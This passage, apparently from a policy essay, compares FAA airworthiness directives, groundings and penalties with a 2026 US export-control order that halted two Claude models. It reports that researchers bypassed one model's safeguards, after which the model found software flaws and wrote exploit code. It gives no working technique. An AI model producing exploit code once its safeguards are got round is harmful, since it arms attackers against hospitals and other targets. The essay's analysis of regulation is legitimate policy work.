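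Fowler's definition of an emergency weakens the case for acting before a hearing. The FAA may skip that hearing because the danger is too urgent to allow time for one, but in Esser's case the agency had waited 17 months, which was ample time to hear his answer. The FAA replied that its delay, though regrettable, did not reduce the threat to safety. That would be a strong answer if the agency had just discovered something new, as it had with the cracks in the DC-10s, but it did not accuse Esser of doing anything wrong after January 1999.

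A better review would ask the FAA what had changed and why it could not hear from the holder before acting. It would also let the holder submit documents in reply. Baird's training records were short enough that a judge could have read them well within five days.

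## Whom the instruments bind and how compliance is enforced

An AD binds whoever operates the aircraft. Under section 39.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), "anyone who operates a product" that does not meet an applicable directive is in violation. Under section 39.9, each flight is a new violation. The manufacturer has no duty under either section unless it operates the aircraft itself.

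An operator must keep complying with an airworthiness directive after making the repair. A minority of a working group that advised the FAA argued that an operator who had once fixed the unsafe condition had no further duty under the directive. On this view, if mechanics later undid the fix, the operator might break a maintenance rule but not section 39.7. The FAA (2011) rejected this view in a proposed legal interpretation, because a directive is meant to keep the hazard out of aircraft in service. The FAA's ban on using a fork-lift to fit an engine and pylon to the DC-10, for example, would have been useless if an airline could comply once and go back to the fork-lift at the next overhaul.

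Some members also wanted operators to be free to skip steps they thought had nothing to do with the hazard, such as the instructions for opening up the part of the aircraft to be repaired. The FAA answered that it may require any step reasonably related to removing the hazard. An operator who objects can comment on the directive or ask permission to comply another way.

### What the manufacturer has to do

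The manufacturer's duties are in a separate part of the regulations, 14 CFR Part 21. Under section 21.3, the holder of a type certificate must report failures and defects that have led to certain dangerous events, such as a fire or a flight control malfunction. Under section 21.99, if the FAA issues an AD and finds that the design must change, the holder must submit a change at the FAA's request. After the FAA approves the change, the holder must make the details available to operators.

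Section 21.99 sets no deadline, so the airlines' aircraft can stay grounded while the manufacturer works on a repair. Commercial pressure from the airlines probably speeds up the repair more than the regulation does.

The FAA can also fine a manufacturer for its own violations. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed penalties of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly over the door panel that blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737-9. It said it found hundreds of quality violations at the factories of Boeing and a subcontractor, and that Boeing had presented two unairworthy aircraft for airworthiness certificates. The FAA did not need an AD to penalise these faults in how Boeing built aircraft and dealt with its regulator.

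A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is both manufacturer and operator, so a rule like section 39.7 would bind it. If other people run copies, the rule would bind each of them, and a separate rule would have to require the developer to supply a fix.

### Other methods and ferry flights

An operator who cannot or does not want to follow a directive exactly as written can propose an alternative method of compliance (AMOC), such as a different repair or a later deadline, that provides an acceptable level of safety. The operator normally sends the proposal to its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees the operator. The inspector may add comments and forwards the proposal to the manager named in the directive, who must approve the method before the operator can use it.

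An operator that has altered its aircraft may also need an alternative method of compliance (AMOC). The FAA's 2011 proposal applied this even to an operator that had replaced the faulty part, because the replacement might have the same fault.

The FAA's MD-11 and DC-10 directive of November 2025 did not bind Boeing as the manufacturer, but it let Boeing decide whether some repairs complied. A Boeing unit authorised by the FAA could approve some alternative methods of compliance, provided that the method met the aircraft's certification standards and the approval referred specifically to the directive.

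A grounded aircraft may also need to fly to a place where mechanics can do the required work. Some airlines have standing permission for such flights, and other operators can apply to a local FAA office for a special flight permit. The FAA may attach conditions or refuse if the aircraft cannot make the trip safely. For the MD-11 and DC-10, the FAA withdrew the usual process and required approval through the alternative method of compliance (AMOC) procedure. This was a reasonable precaution because an engine could detach as easily on a flight to a repair shop as on a commercial flight.

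### How the FAA knows who has complied

The FAA can use the aircraft register to find out whom to notify, but not whether an owner has done the work. It acknowledged in 2011 that it lacked the resources to find out how every aircraft had been modified. It relies on the operator's maintenance records, which under 14 CFR 91.417 must include the status of each applicable AD, the method of compliance and, for a recurring inspection, when the next one is due. For an airline, the principal maintenance inspector is supposed to make sure the system behind those records works.

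Southwest Airlines showed how this can fail. After an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988, the FAA required airlines to inspect certain 737s for cracks. Under the rule in force in 2007, inspections were due after 35,000 flights and then every 4,500 flights. An aircraft making five flights a day would need one about every two and a half years, and an airline with a large fleet would have to track a different date for each aircraft.

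On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed inspections, and it told its principal maintenance inspector the next day. The airline first thought 100 aircraft might be affected, but later settled on 46. Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, wrote in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA’s Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008) that both the airline and the FAA inspector had a duty to ground the aircraft at once. Neither did, and Southwest made another 1,451 flights with them, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, before it finished the inspections on 23 March. Scovel reported cracks in five aircraft, while Business Travel News' *Washington Wire* reported six.

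The inspector had instead encouraged Southwest to use the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme. An airline that reports its own violation can receive an administrative letter instead of a fine, provided the violation does not appear intentional and the airline ends it at once and corrects the cause. In its disclosure of 19 March, Southwest indicated that it had stopped flying the aircraft, although the inspector knew it had not. To correct the cause, the airline said it had counselled its staff and planned to add an employee to the group that handled directives. The inspector accepted this and closed the case, and the programme did not require anyone above him to review it.

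Two other FAA inspectors reported what he had done. One of them then lost his oversight duties for five months because of an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated.

*Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (Scovel, June 2008) found that the FAA had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999. The Southwest manager who ran that system and dealt with the FAA was a former FAA inspector. He had reported to the same principal inspector and had moved to the airline in two weeks. The FAA did not ask which aircraft had missed the inspection until November 2007, eight months after the disclosure, so it could not check the airline's list before then. When Scovel asked Southwest to confirm its figures in March 2008, the airline found another aircraft that had made 889 flights in breach of the same directive.

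### What the violations cost Southwest

On 6 March 2008 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million civil penalty against Southwest for operating 46 aircraft on 59,791 flights without required inspections. The proposed penalty was a record, slightly above the $10 million TAG Aviation USA had paid the year before, according to AIN's *FAA ‘Willing to Accept’ $10.2 Million from Southwest* (2008). The FAA and Southwest settled for $7.5 million on 2 March 2009 (AIN, 2009).

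The table compares both amounts with an invented penalty of $1,000 a flight.

| | Total | Per aircraft | Per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented penalty | $59.8 million | $1.3 million | $1,000 |
| Proposed penalty | $10.2 million | $222,000 | $171 |
| Settlement | $7.5 million | $163,000 | $125 |

If the FAA could charge $1,000 only once per aircraft, the total for the 46 Southwest aircraft would be $46,000, which a large airline would hardly notice. Charging per flight multiplies that by about 1,300, the average number of flights each aircraft made. The 46 aircraft were less than a tenth of Southwest's fleet, but a short-haul airline builds up flights quickly. Counting this way would produce enormous totals for an AI model if each answer to a user were a violation, so Congress would have to account for that when setting the penalty per answer.

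The settlement's average of $1.25 for each of the six million passengers Scovel estimated the aircraft had carried is a misleading measure of how strongly it deters violations. A news report that forum user Big Slick reposted in *Southwest faces penalty on plane cracks* said that all but $200,000 of the proposed penalty was for the 1,451 flights after Southwest discovered its mistake. Aviation Week's *Southwest, FAA settle on $7.5 million penalty for 737 rules violations* also tied the case to those nine days in March.

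The report counted the 1,451 flights separately from the 59,791. That is probably right, because the two figures add up to 61,242, only 18 more than the total in Scovel's testimony. On these figures, the FAA proposed to fine Southwest about $3 for each flight before the discovery and $6,900 for each flight after it.

This difference makes sense. Southwest Airlines (2008) described the missed check as one of many routine and overlapping inspections, and the FAA learned about it only because the airline came forward. If airlines faced the full penalty for every past flight, many would have good reason to keep quiet about mistakes they found in their own records. That argument does not cover flights after the discovery, because an airline that knows it has missed an inspection can ground the aircraft, and the programme's conditions required Southwest to do so.

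The settlement also required Southwest to pay another $7.5 million if it failed to complete 13 safety measures, according to AviationPros' *FAA settles Southwest Airlines civil penalty for $7.5 million*. The measures included giving FAA inspectors better access to the information the airline used to track maintenance.

The FAA's own role was harder to fix, because fining an airline does little about an inspector who tells it to keep flying. Scovel had recommended rotating supervisory inspectors so that they did not grow too close to an airline, but the agency refused. Years later, an FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had again accepted disclosures that did not qualify, two of them about accidents in 2019. The office had also knowingly let the airline fly 88 aircraft whose required inspections were incomplete.

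### Aircraft from other countries

The FAA's directives cover US-registered aircraft. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft is registered decides whether it is airworthy, and other countries must recognise that country's certificate if the requirements for issuing it meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets those standards in Annex 8 to the convention.

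The authority that first certified a design usually knows most about it, so others tend to follow its directives. The FAA sends its emergency directives to foreign authorities, which normally adopt them or issue something similar. The FAA normally does the same with foreign authorities' directives on their own designs. Its proposal on the Falcon landing gear, for example, followed a European directive. But each authority decides for itself and may choose a different remedy or let its aircraft return to service sooner.

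In June 1979 European authorities returned their DC-10s to service before the FAA did, but the FAA would not let those aircraft into the United States. It relied on Special Federal Aviation Regulation 40, a ban that it had issued the day it suspended the type certificate and that also covered aircraft registered abroad. The D.C. Circuit's *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981) describes what followed.

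At first there was little dispute, because many foreign governments had provisionally suspended the airworthiness certificates of their own DC-10s. European authorities and airlines then worked out a special programme of inspection and maintenance. Representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines reviewed it in Zurich on 18 June, with three FAA observers present. The next day the British Civil Aviation Authority made the programme compulsory and lifted its suspension, and other European authorities took similar steps.

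On 25 June the Europeans asked the United States to admit the aircraft they had cleared, citing Article 33 and pointing out that the FAA had produced no evidence that their requirements fell below the international minimum. The United States refused. British Caledonian went to court two days later, and Lufthansa, Swissair and Balair followed in July. The FAA lifted the ban on 13 July, when it restored the type certificate, so for more than three weeks a British DC-10 could legally carry passengers in Britain but could not land in New York.

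### Why the court ruled against the FAA

The government first argued that the case was moot because the ban had ended. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the ban's five weeks were too short for a court to decide the case, and the FAA still claimed the power to do the same thing after another crash.

The Federal Aviation Act required the FAA to act consistently with US treaties, and the court held that Article 33 applied without further legislation. The United States could refuse to recognise a foreign certificate only if the issuing country had not observed the minimum standards. The FAA had never said that any of the countries involved had failed to observe them.

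The government's main answer was Article 9(b), which lets a country temporarily prohibit flying over its territory in an emergency. The court read this as a power to close airspace to all aircraft because of conditions on the ground, so a country could not use it to keep out one type of aircraft because of doubts about its design.

The FAA also relied on its agreements with individual countries, which allowed it to restrict a foreign airline if its government was not maintaining safety standards. Again, the FAA had not accused any government of this. The court accepted that accusing a friendly government would be diplomatically sensitive, but said the United States "must grasp that nettle" if it wanted to rely on this ground.

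The FAA's best argument was that the foreign certificates depended on the American one. Annex 8 lets a country rely on the original approval of a design when it certifies its own aircraft. If the FAA had withdrawn that approval, the foreign certificates might have lost their legal basis. The court did not decide the point, because the record did not show that the foreign authorities had relied on the US type certificate. The British said they had used it as a starting point but had asked for more evidence, including on metal fatigue. A country that had copied the FAA's approval would have had a weaker case.

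Under the decision, the FAA could keep a foreign aircraft out only if it doubted the standards of the authority that certified it, but soon after a crash regulators usually doubt the aircraft itself. People living near O'Hare were in as much danger from a foreign DC-10 as from an American one. However, the European authorities had investigated the aircraft and imposed a detailed inspection programme before they let it fly. If every country could overrule such judgements, an airline could have to satisfy a different regulator at each end of a route.

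No comparable treaty requires the United States to recognise another country's approval of an AI model, so a US agency could ban a foreign model without facing this objection.

### The 2019 ban on foreign 737 MAXs

In March 2019 the FAA again barred foreign aircraft of a single type from US territory, this time by emergency order. As in 1979, it did not find that any foreign authority's standards were too low. The order's ban on foreign aircraft was therefore open to challenge under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning.

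The FAA's reliance on its emergency power for the 2019 order would do little to distinguish the two bans, because it had also used the earlier version of that power in 1979 to issue Regulation 40 without notice or a hearing. The FAA could argue more boldly that section 46105(c) exempts it from the duty to act consistently with treaties, now 49 U.S.C. 40105(b), because the section lets it act "without regard to this part" and the duty is in the same part of the law. But Congress apparently adopted those words only to shorten the text, so they are weak evidence that it meant to let the FAA break treaties.

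Foreign airlines had little reason to challenge the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019. Other authorities had already grounded the aircraft, so an airline that won the right to fly it to the United States would still have needed permission from its own government. The DC-10 dispute, by contrast, began when European authorities cleared the aircraft but the FAA did not.

The FAA's plan for foreign 737 MAXs after it lifted the ban in November 2020 was much closer to what the D.C. Circuit had demanded. To restrict a country's aircraft, the FAA would have to state that it objected to that country's own requirements.

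## The June 2026 government order against two Claude models

The closest AI equivalent of an FAA grounding so far came on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before letting foreign nationals use two of them. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The Department used its power over exports, which Congress granted for a different purpose from the FAA's powers. It did not publicly explain the danger.

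### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

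The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026), a customer, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short request about once a minute. The last successful request went out at 9:57 pm, and the next one failed at 9:59. If the 90 minutes ran from the letter's arrival, he still had access to the model three hours after the deadline.

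Even so, Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers within about five hours of hearing from the government. The FAA took a day to ground the 737-9 after the panel blew out and four days to ground the MD-11. Anthropic could act quickly because customers used the models over the internet and had no copies, so it did not have to find them or rely on them to obey.

### Why everyone lost access

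Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted it in a report that The Straits Times also ran, under the title *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

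Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and does not have asylum or a similar protected status, as the law firm Finnegan explains. The letter therefore barred a French exchange student in Chicago from using Fable 5, but not a French neighbour with permanent residence. An internet address can be used to find a user's rough location, but not their immigration status. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

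It also had good reason to cut off too many people rather than too few, because wilfully violating an order under the export statute is a crime, according to a Justice Department court filing. Southwest, by contrast, paid a civil penalty for flying uninspected aircraft.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American who knew the bypass could have kept using it without any breach of the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected businesses, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on nationality. A developer that installs them could obey the next such order by cutting off only foreigners, so the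 same legal instrument may not halt a model for all users next time.

The letter also covered people whose work could have helped fix the problem. Anthropic's own foreign employees needed a licence to use the models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The FAA's 737 MAX order allowed for test flights. A licence could have served the same purpose here, but the Commerce Department did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until two weeks later, and only for Mythos 5.

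### A power over exports

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The controls can also apply inside the United States. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

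The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually sets these requirements in published regulations, but it can also impose one on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, BIS relied on two provisions for the Anthropic letter. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS notify a company individually that it needs a licence for specific exports, but only if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve or reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

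This finding is very different from an FAA finding of an unsafe condition. The FAA considers whether a product is likely to hurt people, while BIS, under section 744.22(b), considers whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to get hold of it. The BIS test could therefore cover a safe product and exclude a model that helped American criminals shut down American hospitals.

The law firm Mayer Brown identified several problems with the order in an article that also appeared on Mondaq as *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Controlled "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. BIS had also stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software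 remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export.

The last of these is the most serious, because customers used Fable 5 remotely while its weights stayed on servers. If sending the model a question from Toronto is not an export, the letter did little to restrict most of what Anthropic was selling. Mayer Brown added that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it. That inference is weaker than it seems, because Congress sometimes legislates just to settle a doubt.

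The government can reasonably argue that a foreign user who receives working attack code from a model has obtained useful technical knowledge from the United States, even though the model has not moved. Reddie described this as treating access to an AI capability like access to controlled technical knowledge, and considered it debatable whether existing law supports this approach. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of that worry.

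Congress attached some procedure to the other provision. In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether the Department had gone through the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before it treated the models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The FAA has to state in writing what allows it to skip public notice each time it issues an emergency AD.

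### The order beside the FAA's instruments

| | Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | FAA instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Stated finding | The legal provisions, without the facts behind them | An unsafe condition for an AD; findings of fact for an emergency order; reasons for a suspension |
| Addressee | The developer | Operators for an AD or emergency order; the certificate holder for a suspension |
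| Scope | Two named models, for foreign persons and foreign destinations | Named aircraft, whatever the nationality of the people on board |
| Publication | None by the Department; journalists obtained copies | The Federal Register for ADs and for the 737 MAX order |
| Chance to answer | Informal talks beforehand, according to an official | Comments after an emergency AD; none required for an emergency order; an answer before a suspension, except in an emergency |
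| Appeal | No ruling on the one known lawsuit | A federal court of appeals, or the NTSB first for a suspension |
| Conditions for lifting | A further letter from BIS | An approved repair, an FAA decision to rescind, or a finding that the design meets the standards |

The June letter most resembles the emergency order of prohibition. Both let one official act immediately on his own judgement, even if no certificated product is defective. But the FAA published its 737 MAX order with three findings of fact, so an airline, a passenger or a judge could see why the Acting Administrator had acted, while Lutnick did not give the facts even to Anthropic.

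The order was also easy to draft. Lutnick only had to name two products, because a single company ran both and had launched them that week. He did not need a register of operators. If thousands of people had downloaded the models, naming them would not have been enough, and he would have needed such a register. Reddie noted the irony that models with published weights had so far escaped export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

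### "A last resort"

The government's defence comes mainly from an anonymous senior White House official, whose remarks to Politico the Atlantic Council quoted. The official called export controls "a last resort" and said the administration had first spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. If officials believed that a bypass had given the public access to those abilities, it was sensible to ask the company to act and, when it refused, to order it to do so.

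They also had a better justification for skipping public notice than the FAA usually has. Announcing a plan to restrict Fable 5 because of a bypass would have encouraged people to look for the bypass and use it before the restriction took effect, a risk that doesn't arise when the FAA warns that an engine might fall off.

That is a reason to keep the details from the public, but not from Anthropic, which had to repair the safeguards. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It disputed that this was dangerous, saying other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Its account and the official's can both be true, because the government may have spent hours asking the company to act without showing it anything persuasive.

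The House members asked when the Department had first raised its concern, whether it had asked Anthropic to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and whether it had supplied the facts. The claim that the order was a last resort depends heavily on the answers. An FAA official who telephones a manufacturer before a grounding can at least point to a crack or a crash that the manufacturer can examine.

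Other critics objected to the lack of a public standard. The Atlantic Council wrote that developers could lose their main products under criteria the public had never seen. It also considered export controls a poor fit because they normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, whereas BIS had cut off a whole class of users. Paubox reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

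The Atlantic Council proposed requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it orders a company to suspend a public model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would have made no difference in June, because the controls lasted 18 days. The written finding would have made a difference, but the proposed threshold is too high for an emergency power. If the FAA had needed to show broad, ongoing harm in November 2025, it could not have extended the MD-11 grounding to the MD-10, which merely had a similar pylon. Requiring a written finding of serious and imminent danger instead would make officials explain their decision and still let them act before the harm occurs.

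In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow bypass would stop the whole industry from releasing new models if the same standard applied to everyone. The company had an obvious commercial interest, but its point about consistency is fair. The FAA can ground one type of aircraft without grounding its competitors because it has evidence about that type. The House members asked Lutnick whether the worrying capability was unique to these models and whether the Department had tested others against the same standard.

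### How the Commerce Department lifted the controls

Anthropic's representatives met officials virtually to discuss the security issues, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The Department had evaluated "diversion risks" in the models, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and it dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. The phrase "diversion risks" at least connects the decision to the military-intelligence rule, though it appeared when the Department relaxed the controls, not when it imposed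 them.

The less protected model came back first, for a few users, while the public version stayed off. This makes sense if the Department was mainly worried about who had access. The FAA can also restrict who flies an aircraft, but this seldom solves the problem, because a defect such as a weak pylon is just as dangerous with a trusted crew.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. The Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.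 Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

Eighteen days passed between the order and the release, the same as between the FAA's emergency AD on the 737-9 in January 2024 and its approval of an inspection method. But airlines knew that an approved inspection would return a grounded 737-9 to service. BIS had told Anthropic by letter to apply for a licence, and that requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

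Anthropic's commitments in the final letter went beyond a repair. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, lists three: looking for security risks and dealing with them, telling the government about malicious activity, and working with it on standards and releases for current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to the firm, he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

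The commitment on future models is the most troubling because it has little to do with the bypass. An AD can require only what is reasonably related to removing the hazard. Regulators sometimes win broader promises in a settlement, as the FAA did when Southwest agreed to 13 safety measures, but Southwest had violated a published rule and was negotiating over a fine. Nobody had accused Anthropic of violating a published rule. An official who can keep a product off the market, and has not said what would allow its return, can ask for almost anything in exchange.

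Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", GovConWire reported. The word "approve" fits poorly with an executive order of 2 June that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Two weeks before Lutnick's post, Kahn (2026) had argued in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States had a licensing regime for advanced AI and did not want to admit it. If so, that regime lacked standards written before anything goes wrong, which are the most useful part of the FAA's regime.

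*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that same month at the government's request, without an order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. A request is harder to refuse when a competitor has just lost its best product, and a court has no order to review when the government only makes a request.

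### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other claims, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Anthropic did not join the case.

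Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the suit after the models became available again. Legion might have been able to continue, since the D.C. Circuit ruled on the five-week DC-10 ban in *British Caledonian* even though the FAA had already lifted it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted half as long, and Lutnick had reserved in writing the right to reimpose them. But Legion was a small company that had its software back, so it had little reason to pay for a precedent. Anthropic had the most to gain from one, but it had just promised to cooperate.

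A court that upheld the letter would have decided only that the Commerce Department may keep foreigners from using an AI model for fear of foreign military intelligence. Lutnick had not claimed the power to take an unsafe model away from Americans, so the court would not have decided whether any agency has that power.

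## Whether an "unsafe condition" can be found in an AI model

The Commerce Department halted Fable 5 without saying what was wrong with it. An agency with the FAA's power to issue airworthiness directives would have to find an unsafe condition in the model and find that other copies are likely to have the same condition. With AI, the second finding is often easy, but showing that the model is unsafe is much harder.

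### One set of weights, many copies

Aircraft of the same type differ in flight hours, hard landings and quality of maintenance, so when the FAA finds a crack in one pylon, it can only infer that others probably have cracks too. Copies of an AI model with the same weights are identical, so a fault caused by the weights is present in every copy.

The inference is weaker when the fault depends on the set-up around the weights. Companies add filters, standing instructions and monitoring software to a model, and decide whether it can use tools such as a web browser. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for estimating AI risk, defines the risk as the expected harm over a period and treats it as able to change with the conditions of use. A regulator would have to specify which set-up it had found unsafe.

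The words "or develop" in the FAA's test would also matter, because an unsafe condition could develop in a model even though its weights do not wear out. Somebody may discover a new way around the safeguards, or connect the model to equipment it can damage.

### No approved design and no flight hour

An AI model has no type certificate, so a regulator has no approved design to compare it with. This matters less than it seems, because an unsafe condition does not have to be a breach of a standard, as the 737 MAX showed. The regulator would mainly lack the knowledge that certification produces, such as what each part is for and how often it may fail.

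*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with industries that have settled the second of these. Aviation has its one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. AI developers instead mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI.

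The plant-year shows that an industry can choose a unit of exposure that suits it. For AI, the unit could be an answer, a conversation, a finished task or a day's work by an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools). No single unit suits every use, because an answer to a homework question exposes hardly anyone to danger, while an agent left running for a week may take thousands of actions. An AI regulator could use different units for different cases, as the FAA does when it schedules some inspections by flights and others by hours.

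The user is a more serious complication. A pilot wants to land safely, so the FAA can treat a crew's likely mistakes as part of the risk. Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards to hack a hospital wants to cause harm, and how much he causes depends on his skill as well as on the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers' thresholds for leaving this unclear. A model might help a novice much more than an expert, or the reverse.

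### Fable 5 and the risk already on the market

In the Fable 5 case, the possible fault was in the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. A failed safeguard is a condition in the product, much like a failed stall warning in an aircraft. The dispute was about how dangerous the failure was.

Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, known software flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said narrow bypasses work against every safeguard in the industry. If that is right, a regulator that counted any narrow bypass as an unsafe condition would find one in every model on sale. The Atlantic Council therefore wants the government to publish the level of severity that separates a bug the developer can patch from a national emergency.

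The company also said nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result. The lack of a harmful result would not prevent the FAA from finding an unsafe condition. AVweb reported that the agency proposed the Falcon landing gear directive before any known failure.

The other defence was that Fable 5 added nothing new. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to the government that more than 100 security professionals signed. SC Media reported that the letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same work. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept",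 a demonstration that someone could exploit a flaw. Defenders need these too. He said only the restricted Mythos models could turn them into fully automated attacks.

In aviation, a fault shared by other aircraft is a reason to ground those too, as with the MD-11 and the DC-10. Each grounding protected the people who would have flown on that aircraft, whatever happened to the others. But if the government halts one AI model, a hacker can switch to another, and his intended victims are no safer. The signatories' argument is therefore mostly about whether a halt would work, and it does not show that the model was harmless.

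A regulator that aimed for zero risk would have to ban every model that can read code, so some comparison with existing risk is unavoidable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends judging a model by the risk it adds when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks. It recommends measuring that increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically.

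The problem is that the baseline for comparison can rise with each release. Suppose a regulator lets each new model add 5 per cent to the risk already on the market. After ten releases the total risk is up by 63 per cent, and after 50 it is more than 11 times the original level, although no single release broke the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, and Ziosi and colleagues call it a "boiling frog".

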